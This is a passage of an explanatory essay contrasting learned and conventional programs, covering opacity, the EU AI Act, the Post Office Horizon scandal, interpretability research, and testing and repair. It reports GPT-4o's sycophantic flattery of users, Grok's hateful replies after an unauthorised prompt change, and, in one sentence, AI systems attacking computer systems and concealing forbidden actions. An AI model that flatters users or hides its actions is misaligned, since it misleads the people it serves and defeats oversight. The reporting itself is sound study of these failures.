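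The case became harder to classify when Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and used training to compress the network's 14 numbers into fewer. The training objective penalised differences from the original network in both the final output and the intermediate results. People wrote the calculation and training determined its encoding, so it makes more sense to call the first conventional and the second learned than to give the whole network one label. Compression can also alter the calculation, so the compressed network may not do exactly what people wrote.

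### Code that a language model writes

Someone who wants the "free" rule today can ask a language model to write it. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous fall. In a survey by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share across the industry.

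A spam rule written by a language model is best seen as a conventional program, even though the model itself is a learned one. The rule is explicit, the computer carries it out line by line, and a programmer can change a word in it. No training procedure fitted it to a collection of sorted mail.

When an AI writes a program, the code can contain rules that no person chose. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a text he had a language model write from a public conversation and his earlier posts, gives an example from MenuGen, his app for turning a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Customers logged in with a Google account and paid through the payment company Stripe. The AI agent that wrote the code tried to match payments to accounts by email address, which fails for anyone who uses different addresses for the two. This rule was still written in the code,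 and someone who understood the system could insist on a permanent user ID instead.

Someone has to review the code that agents write, and that takes time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms. They found that after firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of updates needed revision.

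The case for calling such code conventional is weaker when an agent writes a program and revises it until it passes a set of tests. If the tests are pairs of inputs and correct outputs, this looks a lot like Gulwani's search for a program that fits the examples. Human programmers also revise until the tests pass, and nobody calls their programs learned. The distinction seems to depend on how much of the behaviour comes from the tests alone. An agent told to "flag messages that mention a prize" only has to put a given rule into code, but an agent given only four sorted messages has to find a rule, and one based on either "prize" or "meeting" would pass. The second agent's program has much the same claim to be learned as the induced tree. Most real requests probably fall in between, with a description that determines some of the behaviour and tests that determine more of it.

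### Rules in a system prompt

Suppose a shop puts the sentence "Do not discuss competitors' prices" in its chatbot's system prompt. It looks like a line from a conventional program, and a programmer could write code that searches each message for the names of competitors and the word "price" and returns a fixed refusal. The code would miss "Is this cheaper across the road?", which contains none of those words, but the chatbot would probably treat it as a question about a competitor's prices. The code would catch every message that contains the listed words, while the chatbot might discuss the prices if a customer kept asking, or if it gave more weight to another sentence in the prompt, such as "Always answer questions fully".

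The difference arises because the sentence is only part of the model's input, and the weights determine how much it affects the reply. A person wrote the sentence, but the model tends to comply with it because of its training. The sentence helps cause the chatbot's behaviour, so in Quine's terms it does more than fit that behaviour. But the computer never executes it as an instruction, so it doesn't guide the output the way a line of code does.

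Changing a sentence in a prompt takes seconds, but predicting the effect is much harder. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reports that earlier research describes programming with prompts as trial and error over many rounds. Requirements written in ordinary language are often incomplete and can conflict.

Developers nevertheless build prompts into larger programs. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) argues that they should keep versions of these prompts, test them and maintain them, as they do with code. He calls the problems that build up otherwise "prompt debt". Developers admit to some of it in their code, and some of it surfaces only when there is an incident. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) joined prompts and code more closely. Their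 system, Nightjar, lets a prompt inside a Python program use the program's variables and control which part runs next. Programs written with Nightjar were on average 39.6% shorter than manually written implementations, with comparable or higher accuracy.

### Software 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

Karpathy, who formerly led AI at the carmaker Tesla, gave these ways of making software their best-known names. In a 2017 essay, quoted in *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017), he described Software 1.0 as "explicit instructions to the computer written by a programmer" and Software 2.0 as software "written in neural network weights". In his 2025 talk *Software is Changing (Again)*, he added Software 3.0, in which people program a language model by writing prompts.

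His example was judging whether text expresses a positive or negative feeling. A programmer can write Python code for this, train a neural network on examples, or ask a language model to do it, perhaps with a few examples in the prompt.

The labels describe well how developers spend their time, whether they write code, collect examples and choose objectives, or write prompts. They also help describe how work moves from one method to another. Tesla's driver-assistance system began with a lot of C++ code and a few networks for recognising images. As the networks improved, they took over jobs such as combining the views from several cameras over time, and the team deleted the C++ code that had done those jobs. Similarly, after Karpathy built his app MenuGen, he saw a model draw the dishes directly onto a photo of the menu in response to a single request, which made most of the app unnecessary.

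A prompt can also replace code that would have to handle too many cases. An installation script for many kinds of computer needs a branch for each, whereas an AI agent with written instructions can inspect the computer and adapt. In his 2026 summary, Karpathy calls this kind of program "less precise, but more adaptive".

The later kinds of software don't replace the earlier ones, though the version numbers may suggest that they do. Karpathy advised people entering the industry to be fluent in all three, because each has advantages. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, disagrees with Karpathy about the third label and argues that it should mean 1.0 plus 2.0, the combination of code and learned models. Wang thinks that engineers who build such combinations have far outperformed people who only write prompts.

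A more basic problem is that the labels mix up origin and form. Software 1.0 is defined by its author, a programmer, and Software 2.0 by the weights it consists of. A Tracr network has weights but was not trained, the induced tree was learned from examples but has no weights, and much of the new Software 1.0 has no human author. In a later description of Software 2.0, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy put more emphasis on origin, saying that people specify an objective and a procedure searches for a network that does well on it.

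In what Karpathy calls Software 3.0, the program is a prompt to a language model. The prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so running it means using a learned program on a particular input, and Software 3.0 isn't a third origin for programs alongside written rules and learning from data. Karpathy compares the language model to an interpreter, the kind of program that carries out code written in a language such as Python. But the Python interpreter follows written rules for what each statement does, while how a language model interprets a sentence depends on its training rather than on such rules.

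### The parts of one chat product

Most products contain both conventional and learned parts. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The machine learning effect* names search engines, image classifiers and speech recognition programs as examples. Lin lists the usual components of a product built around a language model, and readers can use his list to follow one message through the shop's chatbot.

A customer types "Where is order 4417?" Conventional code receives the text and may pass it through a filter for forbidden content. Other conventional code then combines the system prompt, the conversation and possibly the shop's delivery policy into the model's input.

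A language model gives the probability of each possible next token, and a written rule, the *decoding policy*, determines how randomly the next token is chosen. Lin thinks the familiar, cautious voice of chatbots is due in large part to low randomness and long system prompts, and that neither is part of the model itself.

In this case the chosen tokens form a request to look up order 4417. Conventional code recognises the request, searches the shop's database and adds the result to the input. The model runs again and produces a sentence saying that the order left the warehouse on Tuesday. Another filter may check the sentence before it appears on the customer's screen.

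| Part of the product | Where its behaviour comes from | What someone would edit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Written code | The code |
| Filters | Written lists of words, training, or both | The list, or the examples |
| Assembly of the input | Written code | The code |
| System prompt | Written sentences, whose effect depends on training | The sentences |
| Language model | Training | The examples or the objective, followed by more training |
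| Decoding policy | A written rule applied to the model's probabilities | The rule or its settings |
| Order search | Written code, which the model's output sets off | The code |

The shop's chatbot is a learned program in how it words its replies, but not in how it finds an order. The model determines whether a search happens and with what number, while the code determines what the search does. Lin adds that the same model can support very different products, depending on what developers build around it.

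### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", so it must distinguish them from other software. Article 3(1) defines them as machine-based systems that have some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and infer from their input "how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, contrasts them with systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

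The recital names two families of techniques that enable a system to infer: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. Its distinction therefore differs from the one between learned and conventional programs, though the two sound very close.

The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines require an AI system to be able to infer, and they count early medical expert systems as AI because those systems use encoded expertise to reach conclusions about new patients. They also say that an expert system acts with some independence, since it can produce a recommendation on its own from what a person enters. The X-ray example fits this description because the engine combined the two rules that people had written.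 The Act addresses the effects of systems on people and their surroundings, and an expert system that was never trained on data can still harm a patient by making a wrong recommendation.

The guidelines also exclude some programs that learned from data, including systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can match, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They acknowledge that these systems may technically count as machine learning. They also treat linear regression, the method behind the delivery formula, as an established technique that doesn't go beyond basic data processing. The shop's fitted line would therefore probably fall outside the Act's definition and the expert system that engineers wrote by hand would fall inside it, whereas classifying the two by origin gives the opposite result.

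Some of the guidelines' examples are hard to reconcile. They list search methods among the AI techniques, but exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with written rules. Samuel's checkers program would presumably count as AI with the weights it learned, but not with weights set by hand. The guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems they count as AI. The day after the draft was approved, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines don't serve their purpose. The complaint seems fair, judging by these examples.

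The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The European Commission intends to update the guidelines as it gains practical experience and new cases arise. The definition matters little to most developers, since the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

### Which features go together

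| Case | Did a person write the behaviour out? | Does the program store readable rules? | What would someone edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Yes | Yes | A rule |
| Fitted line | No | Yes, as a formula | The data |
| Induced tree | No | Yes | The examples |
| Flash Fill | No | Yes | The examples |
| Tracr network | Yes | No, only its source is readable | The source |
| Code from a language model | Usually only a description of it | Yes | The code |
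| System prompt | Only the instruction | The instruction, but not how the model applies it | The instruction |

A program's origin, its form and how it gets changed usually go together for practical reasons. People write rules in a form they can read and edit. Training works best with large sets of numbers that it can adjust a little at a time, which people can't do much with by hand. But form is a poor guide to origin, because a small enough set of numbers is readable, a training procedure can produce text, and a compiler can turn text into weights.

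The way people change a program is more closely tied to how it was made. Someone can edit an induced tree or a number in a Tracr network by hand, but the change is lost when the program is rebuilt. A lasting change has to be made to the examples the tree was induced from or the RASP source the network was compiled from. Code from a language model is different because developers normally keep it and edit it directly, as they would code that a person wrote. People can also edit a system prompt directly, but it is only part of what produces the behaviour, and the same sentence may have a different effect when the company replaces the model.

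## Learned and opaque are different properties

Whether a program was learned and whether people can follow it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A short decision tree induced from data is a learned program that anyone can read. Someone who has only the weights of a Tracr network would struggle to work out what it does, even though it is a conventional program.

A program is *opaque* to a person who can't follow why it produces its outputs. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know everything that matters for understanding it. So a program can be clear to the programmer who wrote it but opaque to the customers who use it, and to the same programmer five years later. Speed has little to do with opacity,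 since, as Creel points out, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow live, but people can examine it afterwards.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) describes three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company or government keeps a program to itself. The second is lack of skill, since most people can't read code. The third is scale and complexity. Training adjusts many numbers at once, and the result doesn't break down into steps that people find natural to reason with, so even an expert with full access may be unable to follow it.

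Burrell was writing about learned programs, but secrecy and lack of skill affect conventional ones just as much. If a bank keeps its written lending rules secret, even simple rules are opaque to an applicant it turns down. Publishing the rules would help that applicant, and a programmer could explain the "free" filter to someone who can't read code. Neither remedy makes a network with billions of weights much easier to understand.

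Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what a skilled person with full access might still not know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which the "free" filter can illustrate:

| Kind of transparency | What the person knows | In the "free" filter |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm, or general method, the program carries out | It flags messages that contain "free" |
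| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | How the code finds the word, and whether "FREE" counts |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular data and hardware | Which message arrived at 9:04, and what the computer did with it |

A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate. When they used both to calculate the same quantity and compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Someone could understand every line of the code and still not know that this had happened.

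Creel also notes that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that is learned. For the three-weight spam filter, both are easy to state. Engineers know a large network's learning algorithm in full because people wrote it. At least in a smaller network, they can also trace how each unit responds to a new image and so predict the answer. But they can't learn from the trace alone why the network classifies the image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

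### All four combinations exist

| | A skilled person with full access can follow it | Even that person can't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote out the behaviour | The "free" rule | A heavily patched climate model |
| Training produced the behaviour | The delivery formula, a short induced tree | A large neural network |

Whyte, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education*, sort classroom activities by the same two questions.

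The delivery formula, 6 + 5 × kilometres, shows that a learned program can be clear. It passes a test that Creel takes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which requires that a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the program's numbers. For 10 kilometres, that takes a few seconds and gives 56 minutes. Creel finds the test too weak if it means following only one input, because a program can have a few simple paths and many bewildering ones. The delivery formula would also pass a stricter test that covered every input, since it treats all distances the same way. An induced tree with ten thousand questions would fail the stricter test, even though each question would be readable.

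Researchers don't always agree about which programs are transparent. The nearest-neighbour method classifies a new case by finding the most similar examples and copying their label. Whyte and colleagues count it as transparent, but one of the studies they reviewed calls it a "black box".

A case from physics shows why learned programs that nobody can follow cause concern. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, one group of physicists considered using deep neural networks to decide which particle collisions to record. The detector registers about 600 million collisions a second, and the selection process keeps only about 100 of them. Some physicists called the prospect of using the networks "a nightmare". Nobody could reconstruct why the network selected some collisions and not others, and a scientist who suspects a mistake can't go back and examine the ones it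 discarded.

Climate models are opaque for a different reason. People build them by joining separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and each addition requires adjustments to the rest. Some of these adjustments are *kludges*, patches that make the combined model work but have no basis in climate theory. As kludges accumulate, the model may no longer carry out the algorithm in its description, and its own developers may be unable to say which part caused a success or a failure. Creel cites the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who think it is impossible to remove this opacity from some models.

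A climate model is still easier to interpret than a large network because its parts have names and purposes. Creel calls its structural opacity an accident of size and growth, since a smaller program of the same kind would be easier to understand. A network has a great many simple units, so mapping them explains very little.

### Horizon

The best-known harm from opaque software in Britain came from Horizon, a conventional program whose developers wrote its accounting rules as code instead of having it learn them from data. The Post Office installed this accounting system in its branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in the software produced false evidence of missing money, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters.

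Horizon was opaque to sub-postmasters mainly because they couldn't see inside it, and most would have lacked the skill to read the code anyway. The code alone wouldn't have been enough to dispute a shortfall at one branch on one evening. For that they also needed run transparency, which means a record of what the system had done with that branch's transactions.

The law on computer evidence made this harder. The Ministry of Justice set out the law's history in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Under a 1984 law, anyone relying on a computer's output in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the output. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing that requirement. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless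 there is evidence to the contrary.

A defendant can challenge the presumption. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the threshold is low in principle, and once a challenge succeeds, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that the system was reliable. But evidence of a fault is usually inside the system. A briefing note by critics of the presumption, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), argues that the presumption is often impossible to overcome when a large institution runs the computer. The person to whom the program is most opaque then has to find the fault.

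In 2019, in a civil case that sub-postmasters had brought against it, the Post Office had to show that Horizon was reliable and failed to do so. Computer Weekly reports that the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the Earth is flat.

The government asked for views on the presumption in early 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not material that a device records, such as text messages and photographs. That boundary doesn't depend on whether a program was learned, so the reform would cover both Horizon, which was written as rules, and a fraud detector trained on examples.

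Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. If someone reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable before admitting it. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules of court procedure. He said this would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter from the minister that gave examples of stricter practice abroad, such as Germany's requirement that systems meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output.

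The change to court rules had not been made by the summer. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. Their explanatory note lists no change on computer evidence, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

During the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A conventional program can become opaque even to the organisation that supplied it, because the organisation no longer has the records. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks on separate computers. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised faults in Capture, the Post Office had no information about it, and campaigners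 and former users had to piece together the details.

### How researchers worked out a network's method

A learned program can also become less opaque. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer did *modular addition*, which in this case meant adding two whole numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network learned the calculation only from examples, although a programmer can write it in one line.

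Nanda and colleagues trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right while failing on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, it began to get the other pairs right. The researchers wanted to know what method it had learned.

The network turned out to represent each number as an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network combined the angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, using a formula familiar from school trigonometry:

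cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* - sin *x* sin *y*

It then scored every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores 1, because its angle is zero, and every other answer scores less.

With one circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. On the 12-hour clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 and the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87. With 113 positions, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network widened this gap by using five circles, each with a different spacing between the numbers, and adding up the scores. Suppose the clock had a second circle that moves 150 degrees for each hour instead of 30. The answer 2 scores 1 again, for a total of 2, while 3 scores -0.87, for a total of 0. The best wrong answers are now 12 and 4, which total only 1, so the correct answer's lead has grown from 0.13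 to 1.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network failed without the components for the five circles, but removing the other components did not hurt its performance. This is much stronger evidence than finding a formula that matches the outputs, because it shows the network depends on the circles to get its answers. In Creel's terms, they had gained functional transparency.

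The explanation applies to the network they studied, not to every network that can add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that small changes in a network's design can cause it to learn a different method for the same task.

### What researchers can read in large models

A single output of a large model is much easier to explain than the whole program. Creel describes LIME, a tool from 2016 that fits a simple weighted sum to a program's outputs for cases close to the one in question. It might show a doctor which symptoms counted most towards a diagnosis of flu. But LIME uses only the program's inputs and outputs. The weighted sum fits, in Quine's sense, the program's behaviour for similar patients, but it needn't resemble what the program does internally.

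*Interpretability* research of the kind Nanda does examines a model's internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of it with a more readable substitute, in which many units responded to recognisable concepts, and traced how those units affected one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced that representation with one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

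That experiment is good evidence that the step about Texas helped produce the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation. Each analysis also covered only one prompt, so it was closer to run transparency than to an account of the whole model.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read in the first place. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves each unit with few connections. They could then isolate small, understandable mechanisms for simple tasks, such as choosing the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one. Setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size less capable, and larger models were hard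 to keep readable.

### What goes wrong when people confuse the two

A sub-postmaster who assumed that any program nobody could explain to them had learned from data might have asked the Post Office for Horizon's training examples. Those didn't exist, and the sub-postmaster needed Horizon's code, its error reports and the record of their branch's transactions. Similarly, a customer baffled by a refusal from an insurer's website can't tell from their confusion alone whether a trained model or a secret written rule produced it.

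Explaining a learned program does not make it a conventional one. Nanda and colleagues made their network much less opaque without changing any of its weights. A programmer could now write the method with the circles as ordinary code, and that would be a new, conventional program. The original network would still have a method that came from training, and it has no line of code where someone could change 113 to 127. The usual way to make that change would be to train it again on different examples.

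## What the difference changes: errors, testing, repair and responsibility

Developers specify, test, debug and change a program differently when its behaviour comes from training. It is also harder to say who is to blame when such a program fails.

### Stating the steps or stating the objective

The person who wrote the "free" rule specified what the filter does, so anyone who dislikes the result can point to the word they would change.

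To get a learned filter, someone has to state an objective instead. "Make as few errors as possible" sounds as if it leaves nothing to decide, but it treats a lost message and a missed spam as equally bad. Suppose training could lead to either of these two filters:

| | Ordinary mail sent to the spam folder | Spam left in the inbox | Total errors | Cost if losing ordinary mail counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
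| Filter P | 4 | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Filter Q | 1 | 19 | 20 | 29 |

P is better if the objective is to make the fewest errors, and Q is better if a lost message counts ten times as much as a missed spam message. The developer who chooses between these objectives affects what happens to a lot of mail without writing a rule about any of it.

Developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't express the desired behaviour in code without relying on outside data, as *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) points out. So they have no complete written description to check the objective against.

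The objective for a chatbot combines several measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI rates them using a set of *reward signals*. The training then changes the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's written description of how its models should behave. The trained model's behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how much each one counts.

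Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct that the company intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. It resembles a specification but, like a system prompt, it isn't code, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. Conventional code can also depart from its specification, but a programmer can then compare the two texts and look for where they disagree.

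### Proof, pass-or-fail tests and percentages

A programmer can prove that the "free" rule will move every message containing the word to the spam folder, including messages nobody has written yet. A message either contains the word or it doesn't, and if it does, the computer always reaches the line that moves it. The proof shows that the code carries out the rule, but not that the rule is a good one. A message about a "free meeting room" still ends up in the spam folder, where it doesn't belong.

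Programmers rarely prove such things about whole programs. They usually write tests that each have one right answer, such as a check that "free prize" goes to the spam folder. If even one test fails, either the program or the test needs fixing.

In their column for Communications of the ACM, Shapiro, Fiebrink and Norvig write that developers of learned programs replace a proof of correctness with a "statistical demonstration of effectiveness". They compare machine learning to physics and chemistry, because developers have to design experiments and draw statistical conclusions from the results. Developers check whether the program performs acceptably after training on a given set of data, and whether a later version does worse.

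If a learned spam filter correctly sorts 980 of 1,000 messages that weren't in its training data, its accuracy is 98%. The messages have to be new because filters with perfect scores on their training data can still disagree about other mail, as two did over "prize at the meeting".

If the 1,000 messages are a random sample of a user's mail, 98% is a good estimate of how the filter will do on more mail of the same kind. The standard error of the estimate is

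√(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The true accuracy is therefore probably between 97.1% and 98.9%, and the user should expect roughly 200 errors in the next 10,000 messages. If spammers change their wording next month, the estimate may no longer apply.

It says much less about one particular message, such as a job offer. The errors might be distributed like this:

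| Kind of message | Number tested | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Everything else | 950 | 945 | 99.5% |
| All messages | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

The 98% describes a collection of messages, each of which the filter classifies either correctly or incorrectly. The 70% is more relevant to someone waiting for a job offer, but it is also an average. The filter might get every offer from a large company right and most offers from small ones wrong. Sending the same offer again won't help, because the filter will classify it the same way.

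A spam filter can be 98% accurate without catching any spam. If only 20 of 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that never flags anything gets the other 980 right.

Percentages can describe the performance of written rules too. Graham measured how much spam a written rule about the word "click" would catch. Developers can also prove things about a small learned filter. With the weights (0, 1, -1), a message that mentions a meeting can score at most 1 - 1 = 0, so the filter will never flag one. The eight-row table of feature words covered everything the three-weight filters could do. With 50 yes-or-no features, the table would need more than a quadrillion rows, so in practice developers of larger programs mostly have to test samples.

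### A faulty line, or a failure without one

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes. According to Sculley and colleagues, the apparent cause was obsolete experimental code still in its system. Programmers often try out an idea by adding a branch to a working program, and an old branch may do no harm for years until something activates it.

A faulty rule can take a long time to find, but it is in the program's text, and finding it usually shows what else it affects. A programmer who discovers that "free meeting room" went to the spam folder because it contained "free" knows that every other message containing that word went there too.

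Suppose the learned filter with weights (0, 1, -1) leaves a piece of spam, "free prize at the meeting", in the inbox. The filter looked up the right weights and did the arithmetic correctly, so there is no faulty line to fix. The error comes from the -1 for "meeting", which the filter learned from message B. But a person had labelled B correctly, and the training procedure adjusted the weights as it was supposed to.

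In a network with billions of weights, developers can rarely trace a failure to its cause in so few steps. One failure also gives them little idea of how many similar ones to expect, so they have to collect more cases and look for a pattern. Some failures will be part of the 2% error rate that they accepted when they released the program.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) acknowledges that the source of a language model's character traits is poorly understood and that these traits can change unexpectedly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a growing need for "forensic investigation" of unwanted behaviour. By then, AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it.

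### GPT-4o and Grok

Two chatbot failures in 2025 had very different causes, according to the companies responsible. In late April, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the problem to training. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

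An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Someone describes a weak business plan, and the model could give either a frank reply or a flattering one. The main signal rates the frank reply 8 and the flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. The overall score is a weighted average of the two signals, and each of three changes moves another 0.15 of the weight to users' ratings:

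| Changes made | Weight on users' ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| One | 0.15 | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Two | 0.30 | 7.10 | 6.20 |
| Three | 0.45 | 6.65 | 6.80 |

A developer who tested each of the three changes separately would see the frank reply outscore the flattering one by almost two points every time. When all three are combined, training starts to reward flattery, though nobody wrote an instruction to flatter and none of the changes would cause the switch on its own.

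OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness as statistical ones, since they also miss whatever nobody thought to check.

Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's account resembled a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug".

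Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions to the model's input, and they stayed in use for 16 hours.

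As at Knight Capital, old text that no one meant to use had become active, and someone could find it and delete it. But reading the text wasn't enough to show which sentences had caused the harmful replies. According to another part of the statement, quoted by Willison, investigators identified them through "multiple ablations and experiments". An *ablation* means taking something out to see what changes. The sentences instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". The company concluded that they had led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

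xAI's account of what changed on 7 July is persuasive, but the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because none of those three sentences mentions Hitler or Jews. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to the training data. Companies initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet, and Hall thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic material. The same instructions might have done little harm if the model had been trained differently.

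An earlier episode, in May, also involved instructions: Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company began publishing its prompts so that the public could review changes. The July failure came less than two months later, through a change in the code that supplied the instructions.

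Both companies made their immediate repairs quickly. xAI removed the outdated code and restructured the system around it. OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night, which reduced the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Going back to the old weights removed the flattery but also gave up whatever the update had improved. A programmer can often remove one faulty edit and keep the others.

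### Repair by editing and repair by training

To repair a conventional program, a programmer edits the faulty part and reruns the tests. The edit may break something else, especially in tangled code. Programmers limit this risk by dividing a program into parts with clear boundaries, so that they can change one without disturbing the rest.

Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning erodes these boundaries. They summarise the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Adding or removing a feature, or changing the kind of values it takes, may change the weights of all the other features in the next round of training. Changing the examples or the settings of the training procedure may have the same effect. In the small spam filter, adding "free pills" to the examples changed the verdict on a message about a prize at a meeting.

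Even correcting an error in the data a formula receives can make its predictions worse. Suppose the map service that supplies distances to the shop's delivery formula, 6 + 5 × kilometres, had always overstated them by 10%. For a real distance of 10 kilometres, the formula received 11 and predicted 61 minutes, which was about right because the shop had fitted the formula to the overstated distances. If the map service then fixes its error, the unchanged formula receives 10 and predicts 56 minutes, about five minutes too few.

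Some teams avoid retraining by adding a second model that learns to correct the first. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of these corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

An average can also hide the side effects. If retraining fixes 15 of the spam filter's 20 errors but makes it misfile 10 messages it used to sort correctly, its accuracy still rises from 98% to 98.5%. To find those 10 messages, someone has to compare the two versions message by message. Lin recommends checking language models for this kind of loss after further training.

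After the GPT-4o episode, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix. They said targeted measures might help a little, but solving the problem fully would take bigger changes to how companies develop and train their models.

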